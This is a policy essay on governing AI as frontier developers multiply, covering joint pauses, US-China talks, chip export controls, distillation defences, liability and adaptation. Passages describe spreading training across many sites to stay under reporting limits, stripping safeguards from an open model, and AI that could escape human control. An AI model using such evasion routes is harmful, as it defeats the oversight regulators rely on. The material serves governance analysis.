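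Having few developers makes a pause easier to arrange but does not make it legal. Under the rule of reason in antitrust law, courts are more lenient toward an agreement whose members have a small share of the market. A pause works only if it includes every developer that could take the lead, so an effective pause will always involve companies with a large share.

### Agreements between governments

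Governments can impose a slowdown by law, and a treaty between them needs far fewer signatures than an agreement between companies. According to ABC News, Amodei describes three possible levels of agreement that would include China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, because both sides would give up some speed without losing their relative position.

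The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have not started to set limits. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In early October, The Star reported that Trump had turned down calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks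 included this, according to Voice of America.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister's office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit on the speed of AI development. Oversight and disclosure are easier to agree on than such a limit, partly because no country has to give up a lead.

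A deal between the United States and China would probably not cover every company that matters. It would cover everyone needed for a short pause, because today's leaders are American and their closest followers are American or Chinese, but it would cover fewer of the developers needed for a long one. Of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, nine were American and one was Chinese. The other six came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The G20 includes all of these countries except the Emirates.

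Each government would also have to control its own companies. The missile analogy is weakest here, because governments own their missiles and can count them, while private companies own the leading AI models. The American framework for testing models before release and the White House accord are both voluntary. A president would probably need new powers from Congress to promise China that American developers will train more slowly. China already makes developers register chatbots before offering them to the Chinese public, but that rule covers public services, not training. Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Each would also need to check the other's compliance, probably by tracking advanced chips.

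### The test with 5, 20 and 100 developers

The White House accord requires little cooperation from its signatories, so more developers wouldn't stop it from working for those that sign, but would reduce the share of the industry it covers. A pause by one company doesn't need rivals' consent either, but it puts the company at a greater disadvantage as more of them come within a few months of it.

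A joint pause depends much more on the number of developers. The table shows how many inspections it needs, and how often the scheme Felstead discusses would stop everyone if each developer had a 5% annual chance of failing a test.

| Developers | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections if every developer checks every other | 20 | 380 | 9,900 |
| Inspections if all use one auditor | 5 | 20 | 100 |
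| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 23% | 64% | 99% |

A shared auditor would solve most of the inspection problem but wouldn't prevent repeated pauses. With 100 developers, some careless company would trigger a pause almost every year, giving the careful ones good reason to leave. The figures assume that failures are independent. They would be lower if similar models tended to fail together, or if the auditor stopped only the models that shared the failed model's dangerous capability.

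With five developers, a voluntary joint pause seems feasible if competition law allows it. With 20, it could still work for a few months if most are well behind the leaders. A longer pause would need laws in several countries, because 20 companies are unlikely to all agree even if each is quite willing.

With 100 frontier developers, a voluntary pause has almost no chance, and even an agreement between governments would be hard to enforce. If most of the 100 were adapting other companies' open models, governments could begin enforcement with the few companies that pretrain those models. But Z.ai built GLM-5.3 without a new pretraining run, so the firms that adapt models could keep making progress for some time. To stop them too, governments would have to find every large chip cluster used for reinforcement learning.

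## Controls on chips, cloud access and model weights

Auditing developers and persuading them to slow down get harder as the number of developers grows, because somebody has to examine or persuade each one. But every developer needs chips, and only a few companies make them. Controls on chips and data centres could therefore still work with many more developers, provided that a dangerous model takes a lot of compute to build and nobody can download one.

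### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

This approach is called compute governance, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the main argument for it. Data, algorithms and trained models cost almost nothing to copy, so governments struggle to contain them. The United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Computing hardware has four properties that make it easier to control:

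- **Detectable:** A large training run needs thousands of chips, which together use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
- **Excludable:** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- **Quantifiable:** Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works.
- **Concentrated supply:** A few companies, including TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, control the main steps in making AI chips.

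Governments could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues describe several possible tools, including an international chip registry, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and hardware that blocks a risky training run unless several parties approve it. They disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

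None of the four properties depends on the number of developers. The number of sites a government must watch depends mainly on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. By the cost formula used earlier, one Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s for that long. Every 10 million H100s in the world can fill at most about 250 sites of that size, whether five developers use them or 100.

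The largest training runs are growing faster than the supply of computing power, so the maximum number of sites that can match the largest run halves each year. The maximum number that can reach a fixed capability rises five- to sevenfold a year, because better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of two to three while the supply grows about 2.5-fold. Compute governance is therefore getting easier at the frontier and harder for existing capabilities.

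### American chip rules and their effect so far

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

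Chinese companies could also use American chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Others could rent the chips. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

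A rule on rented compute took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes American-owned buyers.

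"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes), or about 760 H100s. At 30% of peak speed, that many H100s could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in five and a half months, but would need more than nine years for a run the size of GPT-5's. The threshold therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to adapt models and run modest training jobs, but not to train a frontier model.

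The best evidence of the rules' effect comes from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all access to overseas compute. The new rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from its planned November release into 2027.

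A longer interval between releases would increase the lag between open and closed models, even if each new open model were as close to the leaders at release as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are three months behind at release, and no other open developer releases a better one in the meantime. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With a release every year, it grows from three months to 15 and averages nine.

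This forecast, however, depends on a complete cut-off. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule has had little time to work. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the controls are partly pushing Chinese developers to get more from each chip.

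Moonshot reached the frontier despite the earlier controls, releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the controls may have limited how many people could use the model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the release because it was short of compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026).

The November rule may also help developers elsewhere. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. Export rules aimed at one country can therefore reduce the number of developers there while making entry slightly cheaper for developers in other countries.

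### Measures against distillation

Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets a follower replace some of its own compute with another company's. The leading developers have responded with technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two that Anthropic introduced. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, and the other strengthens the isolation between older and newer models. One anonymous source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards of this kind had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This is some evidence that distillation helps Z.ai a good deal and that leaders can make it harder, though it comes from only one person.

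Legal measures are less advanced. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a bill that would have the government's standards institute, NIST, help companies counter distillation by foreign rivals. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports a separate House bill and wants the government to put the companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The government had listed none of them for distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou. Listing alone might not achieve much. Z.ai is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and still built GLM-5.3.

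These defences also get harder to maintain as the number of leading developers grows. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a leading developer may be able to block a rival's own requests, but that it is much harder to stop the rival from buying other customers' conversations with the model.

### Customer checks, inspections and threatened sabotage

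Three further proposals rely on large training runs being easy to see.

**Customer checks** would require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify their customers. American export rules already require some of this. The January rule makes checks on customers and remote users a condition for H200 sales to China, and the November rule gives data centres a reason to find out where each customer's ultimate parent is based. Sastry and colleagues suggest a broader version in which cloud providers and AI developers would report large training runs.

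The OECD's database covers 51 cloud providers, so a regulator would deal with tens of companies, and that number needn't grow if the number of AI developers rises from 5 to 100. Each provider would have more customers to check, but checking a customer's identity takes far less work than testing a model. A customer could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several providers, so the regulator would have to combine the providers' reports. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google, would have to report on themselves.

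**Inspections of data centres** could verify a treaty that limits training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the strictest proposal, published by Scher and colleagues in 2025. The proposal would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and require registration of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3 and every current frontier model.

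The number of sites to inspect depends almost entirely on the limit. For every 10 million H100s, the maximum is about 250 sites at 10^26 FLOP but about 26,000 at 10^24, and there could be up to 625,000 groups of 16 chips. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, visiting 250 sites once would take 14 years. The real number of sites is smaller because owners concentrate chips in very large data centres, which satellites can find. But Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, so inspectors would still need access or reliable reports from the owner.

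**Deterrence by sabotage** needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a major power would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival build AI that could dominate it or escape human control. Since every power knows this, none should try to build such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Attacks could range from spying and covertly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

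Deterrence requires each power to find its rivals' dangerous projects in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff is stable only if each side can both see and sabotage the other's projects. If a decisive model needs a training run as large as Grok 4's, then for every 10 million H100s, at most about 50 sites could complete it in 100 days. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spying and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

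Deterrence weakens as the number of developers grows, because it could fail if a government misses even one dangerous project. If a government has a 95% chance of finding each dangerous project, it finds all of them 77% of the time with 5 projects, 36% with 20 and less than 1% with 100. Having a larger number of powerful states also makes mistaken sabotage more likely, since any state that feels threatened can attack, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. If each state has a 2% chance a year of wrongly attacking a harmless project, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4% with two states and 18% with ten.

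*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence seems the weakest of the three proposals because its failure could start a war, whereas missing a cloud customer or an inspection allows one unlawful training run.

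| Measure | What someone must watch | Number today | Effect of going from 5 developers to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | Chip makers, resellers and data centres abroad | A few makers, many resellers | Small |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers | Tens | More customers, but few more providers |
| Treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP | Data centres large enough for such a run | At most about 250 per 10 million H100s | Small |
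| Treaty that registers groups of more than 16 H100s | Every such group | Up to 625,000 per 10 million H100s | Small |
| Threatened sabotage | Every project that could give a decisive lead | At most about 50 sites per 10 million H100s | Large, because one missed project may be enough |

### When dangerous capabilities need less compute

As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more developers can reach it at smaller sites. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP today and that at most 250 sites can do such a run. If the maximum number of sites that can reach the capability rises five- to sevenfold each year, it will be between 31,000 and 86,000 after three years.

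A government could lower its compute threshold as methods improve, but the threshold would soon cover ordinary businesses and universities. Some dangerous models may need little compute from the start. Sastry and colleagues list small, specialised models among the limits of compute governance. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. About 40 H100s can do that much computation in 100 days, and satellites will not detect so few chips.

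Compute controls therefore work best for gaining time before a new capability spreads. A country that restricts chips gets some years in which few developers have the capability, but it can't expect the same threshold to keep working.

### Training over many sites

Chips in one training run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them in one place. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) describes what was then the largest collaborative run of this kind. Participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections.

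That took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of the compute used for DeepSeek's V3 and about a thousandth of that used for Grok 4. Rahman reports that the model matched the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. Training over the internet works but is still far behind the frontier. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that long-distance delays and slow participants make it hard to keep such runs fast and stable.

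Rahman simulated runs far larger than any published one and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site below every proposed reporting limit, though at a higher cost. Rahman considers the figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs.

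Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to detect, but it takes more chips because it is less efficient. It would weaken inspections of large data centres most, while export controls and chip registries would still limit how much a developer could do. Rahman recommends a registry that can verify each chip's location, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. A secret run across hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them might report it. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman suggests extending the rewards to people who report unauthorised training.

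Location checks would need new chips or specific firmware, so they would miss many of the chips already in use. A company that openly spreads a training run over several very large data centres is much less of a problem, because satellites can still detect each one.

### Weights that are already public or stolen

Anyone who downloads or steals a trained model doesn't have to pay to train it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. If each copy needs 50 chips, 10 million chips could run 200,000 copies in as many places. Chip controls can't keep a small group from running one copy, but they can still limit how many copies one attacker runs at once, which matters if an attack needs thousands of AI agents.

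The number of developers doesn't matter for controls on model weights, because one published model or one successful theft is enough to defeat them. The United States has also moved away from export controls on weights. The November rule removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for them as part of its worldwide licensing system.

A government can forbid future releases of model weights, but it can't recall copies that have already been downloaded, which work without further contact with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A recall order would reach only owners who are known and willing to obey. The committee compares this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme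 to remove from American networks, though officials could find and remove that equipment more easily than copies of a model.

People can already do harm with existing copies. The committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. It also says a user can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars of compute.

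Developers can leave a dangerous skill out of a model before they publish it. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding skills, because it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" through open weights. Teaching a model a skill it never learned should take more work than removing its refusals, though someone with suitable data and chips could still try. China's government also proposed in October to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools that search for software vulnerabilities.

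### Why delay may still be worth having

Limits on new releases can be useful even though old weights remain available. Improving a published model takes data, chips and skilled staff, and the next generation of models would have abilities that existing copies lack. A limit that delays those abilities by six months gives defenders six more months to prepare.

Suppose that a new model can find a certain kind of security flaw and that defenders fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After five months, the time GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview, 59% of the systems would still be vulnerable, compared with 31% after 11 months. If defenders fix nothing until an attack happens, a longer delay postpones the damage but doesn't reduce it.

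Delaying the release of open models also has drawbacks. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Companies that build on open models would have to wait for better ones or pay a closed developer. Delay is easier to justify for a specific ability, such as building a complete cyberattack, than for open models in general.

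Limits on open weights depend more than any of the chip controls on the number of developers staying small. A single developer can defeat a limit by publishing a model with the restricted ability, just as a single refusal can block a joint pause. The limit also has to apply in the countries where the most capable open models are developed. An American limit could delay models such as Amazon's Ergo and Thinking Machines' Inkling, but the open-weight model that NIST has identified as the most capable at hacking came from Z.ai in Beijing.

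## Measures for many developers, and whether to keep the number small

A government that can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading can still reduce the harm it causes. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controls on developers become less practical as developers multiply, because a rule about a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps private citizens. They want governments to add measures that work whoever built the model. For example, a company can protect itself from a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to its staff without knowing which model the criminal used. It can make staff contact details harder to find, warn staff about suspicious emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

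### Hardening software and biosecurity

A strong defence can make up for a large number of developers. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one developer wrongly publishes a dangerous model is 10% with 5 developers and 87% with 100. Suppose that one attack follows and that defences stop nine attacks in ten. The chance of a successful attack with 100 developers is then 8.7%, slightly lower than with five developers and no defences. But if ten separate attacks follow, the chance that at least one succeeds is 57%, so a defence against a common kind of attack has to stop far more than nine in ten.

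Companies can harden software by finding and fixing its flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations used the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as serious. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the flagged flaws would be serious. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75, or about 2% of that estimate.

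Anthropic expected many more patches in the following weeks, but some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Patching therefore mainly takes skilled labour, much of it unpaid. Companies that fix their own code are faster. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Even after a patch is released, a flaw remains dangerous until users install the update.

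Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included rules for this. Screening causes some delay and requires experts to review false alarms, and a customer can evade it by going to a supplier that doesn't screen or by using AI to disguise the order. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed many toxins whose sequences AI had rewritten, though an update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes training defensive models on malicious DNA designs as well as on ordinary attacks such as phishing. Pilz and colleagues warn, however, that biology may favour attackers so heavily that better models would not be enough to protect people.

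### Liability and insurance

A court can hold a company liable even if no regulator had heard of it. Developers that expect to pay for the harm their models cause have a reason to prevent it, and insurers can strengthen that reason by charging careless developers more. Premiums and litigation can cost a lot. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case and that its insurance didn't cover the whole amount.

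Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million. A company with $50 billion in assets would bear all of that loss, but one with $20 million can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. Liability therefore works best in an industry of a few rich companies, although courts don't need a list of developers to impose it. It works worst against someone who modifies an open model anonymously or in a country that won't enforce a judgment.

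Compulsory insurance would fix part of this problem if insurers were willing to sell it. According to Semafor, OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, far less than it might have to pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Many insurers are also withdrawing. The law firm Fenwick describes a standard clause from January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely large losses.

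American nuclear operators share a fund of about $16 billion for accidents. AI developers could do the same, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. But a shared fund needs a known list of members who can pay, so it would suit 5 developers much better than 100.

### Duties on hosts and users, and incident reporting

Governments can also regulate the companies that host or use models. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that these companies could report statistics on how people use AI and keep records of what AI agents do. Some rules would apply only to a single use, such as a 2023 bill in Congress that would have required human control over any decision to launch nuclear weapons, whichever company's model the military used. Duties on hosts can also cover foreign developers' models, because an American cloud company that offers Kimi K3 has to follow American law.

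These duties cost money for monitoring and staff, and customers lose some privacy. They also leave two large gaps. No host monitors the outputs when an attacker runs an open model on rented or stolen chips. And Lawfare points out that rules about deployment miss the risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

Regulators could learn from incident reports which harms are happening, and insurers would get data they lack. The Institute for Law & AI says insurers struggled to price cyber risks because most companies didn't have to report attacks and kept quiet to protect their reputations. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The US cybersecurity agency estimated in 2024 that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, or roughly $750 per organisation per year. For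 AI, Allen proposes a government database modelled on aviation's reporting system. But reports come too late to prevent the first disaster of its kind, and the victim of an attack often can't tell whether AI played a part.

### Using the leaders' lead time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes using the gap between the leading developers and everyone else to prepare. She calls this gap an **adaptation buffer**. It begins when experts can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, pay for vaccines that work against many viruses, and help power and water companies improve their security.

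Delaying wide availability or forecasting the capability earlier would lengthen the buffer. A clear forecast six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have given defenders 11 months to prepare instead of five. In the earlier patching example, the extra six months would nearly halve the share of systems still vulnerable when open models caught up.

Project Glasswing shows how a leader can use such a buffer and how limited the help may be. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. Many of these systems benefit when a partner fixes software they share, but they still have to install the fix.

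The lead-time plan depends more than any other measure here on having few developers at the front. A developer has to be ahead, recognise what its model can do, warn others and give up sales while they prepare. If 20 developers reached the capability in the same month, one that released it immediately would end the buffer for everyone. Anthropic has shown some willingness to wait. It restricted Mythos Preview, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that it also delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI. But a delay by one company lengthens the buffer only if its closest rivals don't reach the capability and release it first.

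Adaptation can also be too slow. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how societies adapted to motor vehicles as encouraging but warns that AI is spreading much faster. Bernardi and colleagues note that reducing smoking took decades after people understood its harms. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests measuring how well a society could cope with particular AI shocks, which would at least help a government judge whether a five-month warning is enough. Toner admits that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm the strategy, that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation better at hacking, and that preparing for misuse may do little against an AI system that escapes human control.

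| Measure | Who has to act | Dependence on few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws | Software makers and users | Low, though early access to the best model helps |
| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers | None |
| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Moderate, because small developers can't pay for large harms |
| Duties on hosts and users | Cloud companies, businesses and public agencies | None, but it helps if there are few hosts |
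| Incident reporting | Victims, hosts and developers | Low |
| Preparing during the leaders' lead | Leading developers, then everyone at risk | High |

### The case for keeping the number small

Some researchers would rather prevent wide access to capable models than adapt to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, also want to indefinitely keep terrorists from getting models that could help them kill large numbers of people. Toner summarises their plan as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The plan is aimed at terrorists rather than competing companies, but a government that enforced it strictly would have to stop developers from publishing capable models, and many newcomers would lose their starting point.

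The case for keeping the number small rests on the fact that one attack could be catastrophic and that nobody can recall published weights. With fewer developers, fewer could make a reckless decision, and there are fewer places to steal a model from. Oversight is also easier. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing the largest spenders on compute, "at least for a time". A leading developer with fewer close rivals is also more likely to be far enough ahead to spend time on safety.

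Supporters of keeping the number small can answer the worry about concentrated power by pointing out that governments already regulate powerful companies, for example by making electricity suppliers serve every customer. It is easier to correct an abuse of market power later than to undo the release of a dangerous model. This is a good reply about prices and access but a weaker one about political influence, because very rich companies can shape the rules meant to restrain them. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are designing for themselves is a current example.

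### The case for more developers

Advocates of competition worry about dependence on a few companies. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that more competition would make the United States more innovative and keep its AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture". Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about innovation, though they think that about four leaders may be enough.

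In a monoculture, a single fault can affect every user at once. Suppose that each model has a 5% chance of a severe fault in a year. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that everyone is affected. If users are spread evenly over 20 models with independent faults, the average harm is the same, but the chance that at least half of all users are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. Twenty companies that all adapted the same open model would give little of this protection, because they could all inherit the same fault.

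AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that independent companies may also depend on the same few cloud providers. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) asked Congress to stop a bailout of the AI industry that was "arguably already underway". If governments believe they can't let a few companies fail, those companies can take larger financial risks at the public's expense.

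A licensing process with unclear standards may also reward good relations with the government as much as safety, Lawfare warns. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that competition could even improve safety, because companies that expect the winner to take the whole market have a reason to rush releases and understate risks. They propose sending each query to whichever of many specialised models suits it best. Several of them work for Martian, a company that would benefit from this. Their argument depends on competition making the prize for winning smaller. If the prize stayed as large, the race models suggest that more close rivals would often increase the pressure to rush.

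The best argument against restricting AI to prevent misuse is that restriction won't work in the long term. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In the same way, as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, enforcing a ban on that capability becomes more invasive and less effective. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* concludes that the task is shifting from denying adversaries compute to hardening the systems that people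 use.

Supporters of restriction can reply that hardening takes time, and that even a year's delay would save lives if vaccines or software fixes arrived during it. Toner agrees and supports limited delays. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to hold back open releases by only a year or two. She also thinks export controls can realistically limit who trains frontier models, but not who runs old ones privately.

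Supporters of few developers and supporters of many therefore disagree less than one would think from their slogans. The danger of misuse is a good reason to delay particular capabilities, such as building a complete cyberattack, but a poor reason to limit how many companies may develop AI. Most new developers would add nothing to the danger until they came close to such a capability, and the few protected companies could keep their power after the delay that justified protecting them had ended. The argument for few developers is stronger if the main danger is that a race between developers produces AI that escapes human control, because the number of close rivals at the frontier then directly affects the danger, and defences may not help.

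### How rules can make their own assumption true

Legislators who expect a few large developers may write rules that only large developers can afford to follow. Those rules would deter newcomers and keep the number small, which later legislators would take as evidence that the expectation was right. As with audits, the cost of compliance would burden small firms most. In the free-entry model, the number of small developers would fall by 29% if compulsory insurance raised their cost of entry from $20 million to $40 million.

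The effect is weaker where some models come from developers that the rules don't reach. Suppose a country has 20 small developers, and another 10 abroad publish models that anyone can download. If compulsory insurance reduced the domestic number to 14, the total would fall by only a fifth, from 30 to 24, and the foreign share would rise from 33% to 42%. A growing share of the risk would then come from developers outside the regulator's oversight, and that share could grow further if they picked up the customers of the six firms that left. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* draws a similar lesson from DeepSeek, whose success showed that more organisations, including potential adversaries, could reach the frontier than people had expected.

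Exemptions can also change what kind of developers enter. The American review framework of August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models, so a newcomer can avoid review delays by publishing its model's weights. If many do so, the framework will keep the number of closed developers small while encouraging open releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

A regulator can check for this circularity by counting every developer whose models people in the country can use, including those its rules don't cover. It can also choose measures that don't add to the cost of developing a model. Screening DNA orders, for instance, puts the cost on DNA suppliers, so it doesn't make it harder for new developers to enter the field, and it still offers protection if there are 100 developers.
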